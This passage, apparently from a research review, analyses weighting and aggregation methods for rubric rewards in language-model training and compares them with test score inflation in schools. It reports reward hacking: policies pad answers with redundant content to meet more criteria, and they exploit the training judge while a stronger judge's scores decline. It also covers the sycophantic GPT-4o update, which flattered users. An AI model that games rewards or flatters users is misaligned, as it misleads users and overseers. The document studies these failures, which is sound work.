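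RubricHub's criteria differ from prompt to prompt, so the researchers defined five dimensions that apply to all the chat prompts: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety boundary. GPT-5.4 assigned each criterion to one of them. Communication style stopped improving while the total kept rising.

Scores on different dimensions tend to rise together, which can hide a problem in one of them. The researchers therefore used a form of whitening that takes the dimensions in a fixed order and removes from each whatever the earlier ones predict:

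$$u_p = \frac{v_p - \hat{v}_p}{\tau_p}$$

Here $v_p$ is the score on dimension $p$, $\hat{v}_p$ is the best linear prediction of that score from the dimensions earlier in the order, and $\tau_p$ is the standard deviation of $v_p - \hat{v}_p$. After this adjustment, both factual reliability and communication style clearly declined.

A whitened score can fall even when the original score doesn't. Suppose instruction following and communication style are both measured in standard deviations and correlate at 0.6. If instruction following rises by 1, the formula predicts that style will rise by 0.6. If style stays the same, its whitened score falls by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. This means that style rose less than the other scores predicted, and the size of the drop depends on how the researchers ordered the dimensions.

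The evidence on conciseness is more direct. The researchers looked at training examples behind the decline in style and found that the policy met more criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant content. They then isolated the conciseness criteria, which carry a third of the weight of communication style. Scores on these criteria fell steadily during training, with no whitening involved.

The result also depends on how the dimensions were grouped. The researchers drew them up themselves and acknowledge that other people might draw them differently. Conciseness was part of the broader dimension of communication style, where its fall looked like a plateau. The fall would have been visible from the start if conciseness had been its own dimension.

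### Competition within each dimension

To keep dimensions with many criteria from dominating the total, the researchers propose fair-race dimension aggregation (FRDA). It compares the answers in a group separately on each dimension and then averages the results:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{d \in S} \frac{r_{i,d} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d + \epsilon}$$

$S$ is the set of dimensions in the prompt's rubric, and $r_{i,d}$ is the score of answer $i$ on dimension $d$. $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores across the group of answers, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The method standardizes $R_i$ again to get the advantage. The method is much like GDPO, with dimensions in place of separate rewards.

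A simpler remedy, averaging the dimension scores with equal weights and without standardizing them, did worse than the weighted sum it was meant to fix. Its average win rate over steps 400 to 600 was 64.76%, compared with 67.41% for the weighted sum and 72.46% for FRDA.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria on content and one on style, all with equal weight, and the policy meets each criterion half the time, independently of the others. In a weighted sum, content has an effective weight of 91%. If the designer averages the ten content verdicts into one score and gives content and style equal weight, style has an effective weight of 91%, because a single yes-or-no verdict varies much more than an average of ten. Standardizing both scores gives each dimension an effective weight of 50%. The simple average had probably reversed the original imbalance.

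FRDA helped in science and medicine too. The table gives average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Benchmark | Before training | Weighted sum | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.75 | 67.41 | 72.46 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.65 | 79.56 | 83.16 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.36 | 40.71 | 49.70 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.59 | 53.76 | 55.68 |

The 9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is the most convincing, since that benchmark is scored without a judge. The gain was smallest in medicine, where the training rubrics weighted the dimensions most evenly, so there was less imbalance to correct.

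Conciseness held up better under FRDA than under the weighted sum, and at step 600 FRDA's average chat answer was 13% shorter. Slower training alone doesn't explain this difference, because the total rubric reward rose about as fast under both methods. But answers also grew by nearly 40% over the last 200 steps under both, so FRDA left much of the pressure towards length in place.

The method also has weaknesses. Equal weighting makes style count as much as safety. Standardizing gives isolated verdicts a lot of influence. If a dimension has one criterion and the judge credits only one of eight answers, that answer scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean on that dimension, even if the verdict is wrong.

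### Filling in dimensions that the rubric lacks

Each rubric in the chat data covered only two to five of the five dimensions, and no way of balancing dimensions can help with a dimension that has no criteria. The researchers therefore added a general preference reward from a model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Such a model may respond to qualities missing from the rubric.

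It also responds to many qualities that the rubric already covers. To avoid counting those twice, the method places the preference score last in the whitening order, which removes everything the rubric's dimensions can predict. It then averages what remains with the whitened rubric dimensions. The win rates on Arena-Hard, again averaged over steps 400 to 600, were:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
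| Rubric, weighted sum | 67.41 |
| Rubric, FRDA | 72.46 |
| Preference reward alone | 77.08 |
| Weighted sum plus preference reward | 78.12 |
| FRDA with preference as an extra dimension | 78.13 |
| The same, with whitening | 79.58 |

The preference reward alone beat the rubric by almost 10 points, and the best combination added only 2.5 more. So for ordinary chat, the rubric added fairly little to a good preference model. But Arena-Hard suits the preference model, since the benchmark also measures which answer a judge prefers. The researchers didn't try the method in medicine or science, where suitable preference models are hard to find.

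Some of the gain may also come from length and formatting. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that a model trained with a preference reward on chat prompts wrote longer answers than its base model (729 tokens compared with 668). Correcting for length and formatting lowered the Arena-Hard win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points. A correction of that size would leave most of the 10-point lead, but it is as large as the gain from combining the two rewards. The part of the preference score that remains after whitening is the part the rubric doesn't predict, and it could reflect conciseness or a bias.

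### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* doesn't change the criteria or their weights, but ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The idea comes from dropout in neural networks, which switches off random units so that the network can't rely on any one of them. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns points only on the steps that use that criterion. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria so that their rewards are comparable.

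According to the paper's analysis, dropout changes only the scale of the average advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. After the division, it can also change which answer is favored. Suppose a group scored on the fever rubric has two A answers (only the referral) and two B answers (only home care), and two of the five criteria are dropped at each step. The triage criterion is kept 60% of the time, along with two home-care criteria, and A then scores 5 points and B scores 4. The rest of the time, B scores 6 and A scores 0. GRPO ignores the size of the lead in such a group, so the A answers get an average advantage of +0.2, whereas the full rubric always gives them −1. This result depends on the weights. If triage were worth 3 points instead of 5, B would score higher every time.

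The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to prompts outside the training data. In the largest medical run without dropping any criteria, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. The table lists the average scores from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600, by the share of criteria dropped.

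| Model size | Medicine: none | 30% | 50% | Science: none | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The researchers trained each configuration once, except for the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, which they trained twice. It scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the second score is no better than training without dropout, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model in science are much less likely to be due to chance. In the tests reported in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, dropout beat the weighted sum by 1.3 to 4.2 points but did worse than FRDA on chat and science.

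Dropout hardly affected each run's best score and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the largest model peaked at 67.5 without dropout, 10 points above its late average with dropout, so a developer who can detect the peak would do better to stop there. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when a run has peaked and can't afford a stronger judge.

Dropout of 50% helped the largest model most on criteria that are hard to satisfy with a template. It raised the pass rate at step 600 from 31.3% to 44.0% on awareness of the user's context in medicine, and from 41.9% to 55.9% on comparisons in science. The pass rate on communication barely changed (35.4% to 35.9%). The 4-billion-parameter model showed no such improvement in context-awareness.

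Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each is independently left out 50% of the time, at least one remains 75% of the time and still rewards the same behaviour. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria into a block and keeps or drops the whole block, so the requirement disappears half the time. In the nursemaid's elbow rubric, for example, three criteria about the injury becoming rare in older children form one block.

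At the same nominal rate of 50%, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout at every model size in both subjects. The largest gain is again doubtful, because it comes from one pair of runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model (25.9 against 23.1), and ordinary dropout scored higher in the other pair (26.2 against 25.1).

The researchers also tested POW3R, which moves weight towards criteria on which the current answers differ. It averaged 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 for plain training. They suggest that POW3R concentrates weight on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. However, RubricHub has no category labels, so this version lacked the category balancing that produced part of POW3R's gain in its original tests.

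### Growth in answer length

Answers grew longer in most of these runs. In the medical and science runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the average answer grew to between 1.6 and 4.1 times its original length. Late in training, every science answer from the largest model trained without dropout hit the length limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers grew without bound, with no matching gain in correctness, once the researchers removed a length penalty from their reward.

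Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), answers averaged 683 tokens before training, 425 after training on human-written rubrics and 364 after training on the paper's own rubrics. *Autorubric* describes a small run on instruction-following prompts in which answers were 33% shorter at the best checkpoint, although length showed no clear trend over the whole run. Answers in that run improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria on content and facts. Each prompt had about seven criteria, compared with roughly 30 in RubricHub, so the model may have had less to gain from adding material.

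Some added length is useful. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that a length penalty cut a model's reasoning from 10,481 tokens to 4,012 and its benchmark score from 24.6 to 20.9, below the 22.8 it had scored before reinforcement learning. The penalty applied to reasoning that the model produces before its answer and that users don't have to read.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. In early experiments, the plans became much longer. In the final version, they limited the length of the plan, which the user reads, but not the length of the model's reasoning. A plan over 750 words lost one point, which was as much as the whole rubric was worth.

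This study also had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
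| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

Training therefore made the plans more useful overall, though also more complicated. When judging whole answers, the experts and a jury of three frontier models had an agreement of only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so model judges deserve limited trust on whole answers.

Feasibility declined even though the reward covered it. Before crediting any criterion, the grader had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, one of which was efficient use of money and effort. But the grader, a frozen copy of the original model, rated efficiency as improving during training, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, rated it as getting worse.

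## Published rubrics and incidents: the values that weights carry

The machine-learning experts in the last study found the trained model's research plans more useful but less feasible. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much feasibility matters compared with usefulness. A developer who trains on a weighted sum has to settle such questions before training, because the weights determine which trades raise the reward. Some developers have published their weights, so outsiders can work out which trades they accept.

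### Weights as exchange rates

As in the fever example, the ratio of two weights determines how much of one item makes up for the lack of another. If a rubric for advice about medicines gives 8 points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 2 points for each minor tip, four tips make up for a missing warning. A physician who rates the warning 8 on a ten-point scale may mean only that it is very important, but once the points are added up, the 8 also makes the warning equal to four tips. Many physicians might choose these ratings, yet few would accept four tips in place of the warning.

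Economists have examined the same problem in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Martin Ravallion worked out how much extra income would make up for one lost year of life expectancy. The 2010 version of the index multiplies a score for each component and takes the cube root. If $L$ is life expectancy in years and $Y$ is annual income per person in dollars, the life score is proportional to $L - 20$ and the income score to $\ln(Y/163)$. For a small change that leaves the index where it was, a year of life is therefore worth

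$$\frac{Y \ln(Y/163)}{L - 20}$$

dollars of annual income per person. In a country with an income of \$40,000 and a life expectancy of 80, that comes to about \$3,700. With an income of \$200 and a life expectancy of 50, it is about \$1.40. Ravallion's own figures ranged from roughly 50 cents in Zimbabwe to almost \$9,000 in the richest countries. The United Nations had given the three components equal weight, and these prices followed from the formula.

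In an ordinary weighted sum, the exchange rate between dimensions is the same for every answer, so it is easier to read. Under conjunctive grouping, it varies, as it does in the index.

Equal weights also determine how much a gain on one item offsets a loss on another, and the result depends on what the designer counts as one item. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of AI models' performance on healthcare tasks, gives five benchmarks equal weight and ranks Gemini 4 Argon first. It also reports separate scores for reasoning and for agency, the ability to carry out tasks. In the table below, the last two columns average those two scores in different ways.

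| Model | Reasoning | Agency | Equal weights | Reasoning weighted 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2 | 45.7 | 49.95 | 52.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.4 | 44.7 | **50.05** | 52.73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.7 | 36.1 | 47.40 | **53.05** |

Claude Opus 5.5 is narrowly ahead when the two capabilities, rather than the five benchmarks, are weighted equally, but GPT-6 Astra leads if reasoning counts three times as much as the other capability. *InclusionMed* acknowledges that its ranking reflects one combination of benchmarks and weights.

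### Points set by physicians

HealthBench's physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring rule, which can be written as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ applies to the answer and 0 if not. For a criterion with negative points, that means the answer commits the fault. Penalties reduce the numerator, but only positive points count in the denominator.

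HealthBench's formula penalizes faults more heavily than some of the training rewards described earlier. Suppose an answer earns all 20 positive points but commits a fault worth −8. HealthBench gives it 12/20, or 60%. The formula used by Mahmoud and colleagues, which credits an answer for each fault it avoids, would give it 20/28, or 71%. The fault lowers the score by 40 percentage points under HealthBench's formula and by 29 under the other, so a developer who reuses HealthBench's points with a different formula changes the physicians' priorities.

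Points express priorities within a conversation, but their value also varies between conversations. HealthBench gives every conversation equal weight when it averages scores, so one point is worth 5% of the score for a conversation with 20 positive points but 1% for a conversation with 100. If two physicians each give an emergency referral the maximum of 10 points, the referral has less influence in the rubric with more positive points in total.

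*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians weighted criteria "without a transparent rationale" for putting one ahead of another. *GAPS* generates its own criteria from clinical guidelines and graded evidence, so others can check each criterion's source. This doesn't fully settle the weights, because strong evidence that a treatment works doesn't determine how many points a clear explanation of it should be worth.

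### A price for length

HealthBench's original score doesn't adjust for length, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria. Its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations from physicians trying out an assistant meant for clinical staff. In addition to the ordinary score, it defines one that adjusts for an answer's length relative to a baseline of 2,000 characters. The adjustment explicitly sets how much more content an answer needs to make up for the extra time it takes to read.

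*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model built from Google's open Gemma 4 and shows how much that rate can matter. At one stage, the developers compared explicit aggregation (a sum of separate verdicts) with implicit aggregation (one overall rating). The table shows scores after 200 steps on HealthBench Professional and on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original HealthBench.

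| Training reward | Hard | Hard, length-adjusted | Professional | Professional, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit aggregation | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| Implicit aggregation | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

Explicit aggregation scores higher than implicit aggregation on both benchmarks when length is not penalized, but lower on both when it is. Its answers had grown to about twice the length of those produced under implicit aggregation. In training, they met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% under implicit aggregation. The developers suggest that an overall rating stops rising when meeting more criteria no longer changes the judge's opinion, whereas a sum rises with each criterion met. They therefore used implicit aggregation at this stage, although a later stage, with rubrics generated during training, again added up separate verdicts.

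The adjusted scores on HealthBench Hard call for some caution because the adjustment was designed for chats with clinicians, while the original benchmark also includes conversations with lay users, who may want answers of a different length. Without the adjustment, the final model scored highest on HealthBench Hard among the models tested, ahead of much larger commercial ones, but the order changed when the developers applied the adjustment.

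### Safety against usefulness

Agents are models that act through software tools, for example by searching the web or deleting files. An agent that refuses every request is safe but useless, so whoever writes a rubric for agents has to decide how much refusing should lower the reward. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports this choice. Its reward has four dimensions: whether the agent uses tools safely, whether it passes safe inputs (arguments) to those tools, whether its final response is safe, and whether it is helpful. The weights depend on the kind of task.

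| Kind of task | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness | Helpfulness as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 29% |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 67% |

On sensitive tasks, which are legitimate requests in risky areas, helpfulness and safe tool use have the same weight, so a full-scale gain in one cancels a full-scale loss in the other. On benign tasks, helpfulness has twice the weight of the three safety dimensions combined. On harmful tasks, it has no weight. Using three sets of weights avoids treating a refusal to steal a password the same as a refusal to book a flight. But while the designers know which kind of task they have created, the trained agent has to infer it from the request.

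The mix of training tasks acts as another set of weights. Loye and colleagues used 2,000 harmful tasks, 235 sensitive ones and 118 benign ones, so only 15% of tasks could reward helpfulness. If every task used all the dimensions with a nonzero weight, helpfulness would have about 6% of the weight on average. Reading only the weights for benign tasks would give a very different impression. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average risk score fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%.

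Loye and colleagues describe their fixed weights as heuristic and chose them over an alternative in which a language model set the weights separately for each task. Across three models, safety was 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights, and usefulness differed by at most one point in either direction. These results are a reasonable argument for the simpler method, but they do not show that 2.5 is a better weight for helpfulness on sensitive tasks than 1.5 or 3.5.

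### Priorities without numbers

To train its open model Kimi K2, the Chinese AI company Moonshot had a copy of the model compare pairs of answers using three kinds of rubric: core rubrics for the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics its data team wrote for particular contexts. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a commentary on the method, lists "Clarity and Relevance" among the core rubrics.

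Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but the judging model may weigh the others against its own prior judgement. Clarity still trades off against other qualities, but nobody has written down the rate, and it can change from one comparison to the next. This flexibility could help when a fixed rate would be unsuitable, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what the model was trained to give up.

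Moonshot warned that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous. HealthBench favours more cautious answers in such cases, since one of its themes is hedging, or how a model handles uncertainty. A carefully qualified answer could therefore do well on HealthBench and badly on Moonshot's rubrics. Moonshot also penalised length, but only beyond a limit that depends on the type of task, where answers are cut off and heavily penalised.

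### An audit of expert weights

If weights express importance, they should roughly match an independent judgement of which criteria are essential. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from a benchmark of professional work and half from one of computer tasks. A panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential to its task. If $n$ of the five said yes, the criterion scored $(n - 2.5)/2.5$, which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the sizes of the experts' weights.

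The correlation between the experts' weights and the panel's scores averaged only 0.195 across 48 rubrics. It was undefined for the other 12, where the panel gave every criterion the same score. In 10 of the 48 it was negative, meaning the experts tended to put more weight on the criteria the panel considered less essential.

The panel consisted of five expert personas that GPT-5.5 generated for each task, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for a task on emergency heart care, and a model cast their votes. Personas from one model are likely to share blind spots, and a human expert may have had good reasons that the model missed. A weak correlation therefore shows disagreement, not necessarily mistakes by the experts. Chance could also explain some of the negative results. The reported statistics imply that the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across rubrics, which is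 roughly what chance alone would produce in rubrics with a dozen criteria each.

The audit also measured how few points an answer could lose by failing an essential criterion. One of its examples is a memo on whether to freeze a project for outside review. In the badly weighted version of the rubric, the right filename, an error figure and clear headings earn 5 points each, while the correct recommendation earns 1, so a memo without the recommendation can still score 15/16, or 94%. In the better version, the recommendation earns 5 points, the error figure 3 and the filename 1, so the same omission leaves at most 4/9, or 44%.

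In the 60 real rubrics, an answer that failed only the lowest-weighted essential criterion would keep 95% of the score on average. An answer that failed one of 20 equally weighted criteria would also keep 95%, so the high score is a consequence of long lists as much as of bad weights.

Another of the audit's tests suggests that reviewers can easily overlook bad weights. Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to the others without changing any wording. Of their 17 general measures of rubric quality, only one changed, and it was the only one whose formula uses weights.

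### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing too readily. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later wrote in a longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

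Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this as putting heavier weights on user satisfaction. That summarizes the effect fairly, but a developer can produce it without changing any existing weight, by adding a new reward. If the only reward has weight 1, adding a second with weight 0.5 reduces the first reward's share of the total stated weight from 100% to two thirds.

OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how this can happen with rewards. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.30 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three new rewards scores the flattering answer 0.12 points higher. Adding one or two of the new rewards leaves the candid answer ahead. Adding all three puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, so a developer who tested them one at a time would have seen nothing wrong.

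The tests before release had a similar gap. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users who tried it rated it well, and the company released it. The new reward measured something close to those users' approval, so their ratings were weak evidence that the reward had done no harm.

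The thumbs-up reward was not a checklist rubric. OpenAI's explanation is its own interpretation of a release that changed several things at once, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. Still, it is a rare public account from a large developer of how adding one reward can weaken another's influence.

### Who sets the weights

Defenders of rubrics can reply that people can at least see the weights and argue about them. A reward model that returns a single learned score also gives some qualities more weight than others, but a developer can only infer those weights by scoring many pairs of answers. *ExecRubrics* (2026) credits rubric benchmarks with making evaluation more transparent because they expose their criteria. The criticism in *GAPS* shows this benefit, since nobody could have objected to the basis of HealthBench's points if the benchmark had consisted of a single learned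 score.

Publishing a rubric lets readers dispute its weights, but it doesn't make every weight easy to dispute. HealthBench has about 11 criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations, which makes more than 50,000 point values. The four numbers for each kind of task in *RUBAS* are much easier to argue about. Readers of a rubric also can't see how leniently the judge applies it. *ExecRubrics* notes that most rubric-based systems depend on a person or a model to interpret criteria written in ordinary language, and that vague criteria can lead raters to fall back on general impressions.

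Experts disagree even about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time overall, and two people saying yes at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin. They disagreed more about emergency referrals (25.8%) than about hedging (19.2%).

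Very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer prompts would therefore reduce disagreement a little. A panel of three language models classified about 70% of the criteria as calling for a value judgement rather than a check on facts or procedure, though their classifications agreed only moderately.

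Borgohain and Mariathas studied verdicts rather than weights. Two physicians who agree that an answer lacks a referral could still differ over whether to deduct 10 points or 4. The audit by Aich and colleagues comes closer to measuring such differences, but it compares people with a model rather than with each other.

Language models now write many rubrics, so they make some of these choices. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes criteria from several professional points of view. The instructions for the "linguist" focus on clarity and coherence, while those for the "AI researcher" reserve a weight of 3 for core technical correctness and the integrity of citations. A final step merges the lists and removes duplicates. This may catch criteria that a single author would miss, but whoever chooses the roles and the merging rules still decides whose priorities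 count.

For *RUBAS*, GPT-5.1 wrote the criteria and the researchers set the weights. On 200 tasks, they compared its rubrics with human-revised versions, which were generally stricter. Scores from the two versions differed by 0.115 on average, about as much as scores varied when GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times (0.120). A developer who lets a model write the rubric can expect some of the rubric's priorities to change from one attempt to the next.

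Patients set none of the point values in HealthBench. In the GPT-4o update, users influenced the reward, but only by reacting to individual replies. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but not how much accuracy they would give up for a kinder tone, and a weight has to specify that trade-off.

### From published weights to behaviour

A published weight shows which trade-offs raise the reward, but it isn't enough to predict which trade-offs a policy will learn to make, because that also depends on effective weights, which change with the policy.

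The names of dimensions can also mislead. Loye and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with one dimension removed each time. The table gives each version's safety score (100 minus the average risk) and its score for ordinary tool use.

| Dimension removed | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Response safety | 72.1 | nearly unchanged |
| Tool-use safety | 78.4 | nearly unchanged |
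| Argument safety | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4 |

Removing the argument safety dimension made the model score higher on safety and lower on usefulness, the opposite of what a reader would expect from the list of weights. Loye and colleagues suggest that this dimension teaches the model to give its tools suitable inputs, which it needs both to complete legitimate tasks and to avoid harm. Removing helpfulness reduced usefulness less than removing argument safety did, perhaps because few training tasks rewarded helpfulness.

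Aich and colleagues propose training policies on sound rubrics and on deliberately damaged ones, then comparing what the policies learn. No such test exists yet for the ten rubrics whose weights conflicted with the panel's judgement. Training one policy on these rubrics with the experts' weights and another with the panel's would show whether the disagreement affects the policies' answers.

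## Schools: what happens when people work to a rubric

Schools have often changed what earns marks, and researchers have recorded how teachers and pupils responded. By the 1980s, many American states and districts were holding schools accountable for their pupils' test results. Educators call tests with such consequences high-stakes. Some of these tests included written answers, which markers scored with a rubric.

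The main worry about these tests is score inflation, which happens when scores rise more than pupils' knowledge does. It is the school version of reward hacking, and researchers look for both in much the same way, using a second measure that nobody has prepared for.

### Gains that a second test did not find

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986, then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is about one month of schooling.

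| Subject | Test C, 1986 (official) | Test B, 1987 (official) | Test B, 1990 (official) | Test C, 1990 (researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Official mathematics scores fell when the test changed, then rose again by six months. On Test C, however, the median school did four months worse than in 1986. After the researchers adjusted for Test C's older and easier norms, it was also six months below its official result. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B.

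The 1986 mathematics scores were probably inflated too, because teachers were used to Test C by then, so pupils did not necessarily know less mathematics in 1990 than in 1986. In reading, official scores rose by only one month after 1987, and the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990 after the same allowance for norms. Of the two subjects, only mathematics had a large gap between the tests, and it was also the one with a large official gain.

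Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions and no consequences, a few weeks after the official one. The median scores differed from the official ones by no more than one month. Another group took a test that covered the same content as Test B but used other kinds of question, including open-ended ones. Even after the researchers adjusted for the harder format, using results from two other districts, these pupils scored lower than on Test B, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading.

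*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, blames inflated scores on cheating and lax security, and objects that the evidence for the other explanation includes an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The secrecy does make the study impossible to check. But pupils did about as well on the second version of Test B as on the first, and leaked answers would have been little help on the second. Leaks are an unlikely explanation here, although the extra practice could have hidden a small effect.

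*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compares gains on the state's own test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils and has no consequences for them or their schools. Gains are given as effect sizes, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, but scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49. A gain of 0.15 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 56th, and a gain of 0.49 would move them to the 69th.

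Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP, well above the national trend, though the state test again showed a much larger gain. The two tests also gave different pictures of the gap between black and white pupils in fourth-grade reading. On NAEP, the gap was a full standard deviation and had grown slightly. On the state test, it was about half that size and shrinking, so officials who relied only on that test would have believed they were solving the problem.

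In Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, a critic replies that scores should rise faster on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a more general one. The objection is fair, and Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail. They ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas. That is a reason to be suspicious of a gap several times the size of the NAEP gain, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is inflation.

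Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' scores on the state mathematics test correlated at 0.46 with their scores on a mathematics test that required written answers, but the schools' average scores on those two tests correlated at 0.02. School averages on the three other tests correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88, so averaging had not simply made the scores unreliable.

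Differences in test preparation could produce this pattern. If a school drills all its pupils on the state test's format, their scores on that test rise together. Their order within the school stays much the same, but the school moves up relative to others. School averages account for only about 8% of the variance in the state mathematics scores, so such shifts would barely affect the correlation among pupils. Klein and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools that they did not choose to be representative, and with so few schools the true correlation could be as high as 0.4.

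### Predictable tests

A test can cover only a sample of what a state wants pupils to learn. If the sample changes unpredictably, teachers have reason to cover everything, but if the same topics return every year, lessons on those topics raise scores far more than other lessons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 40 standards (statements of what pupils should know) and that ten of them carry 70% of the test's points every year, 7% each, while the other thirty carry 1% each. A lesson that improves pupils' results on one standard by ten percentage points adds 0.7 points out of 100 if that standard is among the ten, and 0.1 if it isn't. As in incentive theory, the payoff is the weight multiplied by the gain, and teachers can infer the weights from old test papers.

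Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, looked for signs of teaching to the test in state test results under No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that made annual testing compulsory. They found that pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests, and took this as a sign that teachers had aimed their lessons at the predictable topics. The inference is plausible but indirect, since teachers might have emphasised the most frequently tested standards anyway.

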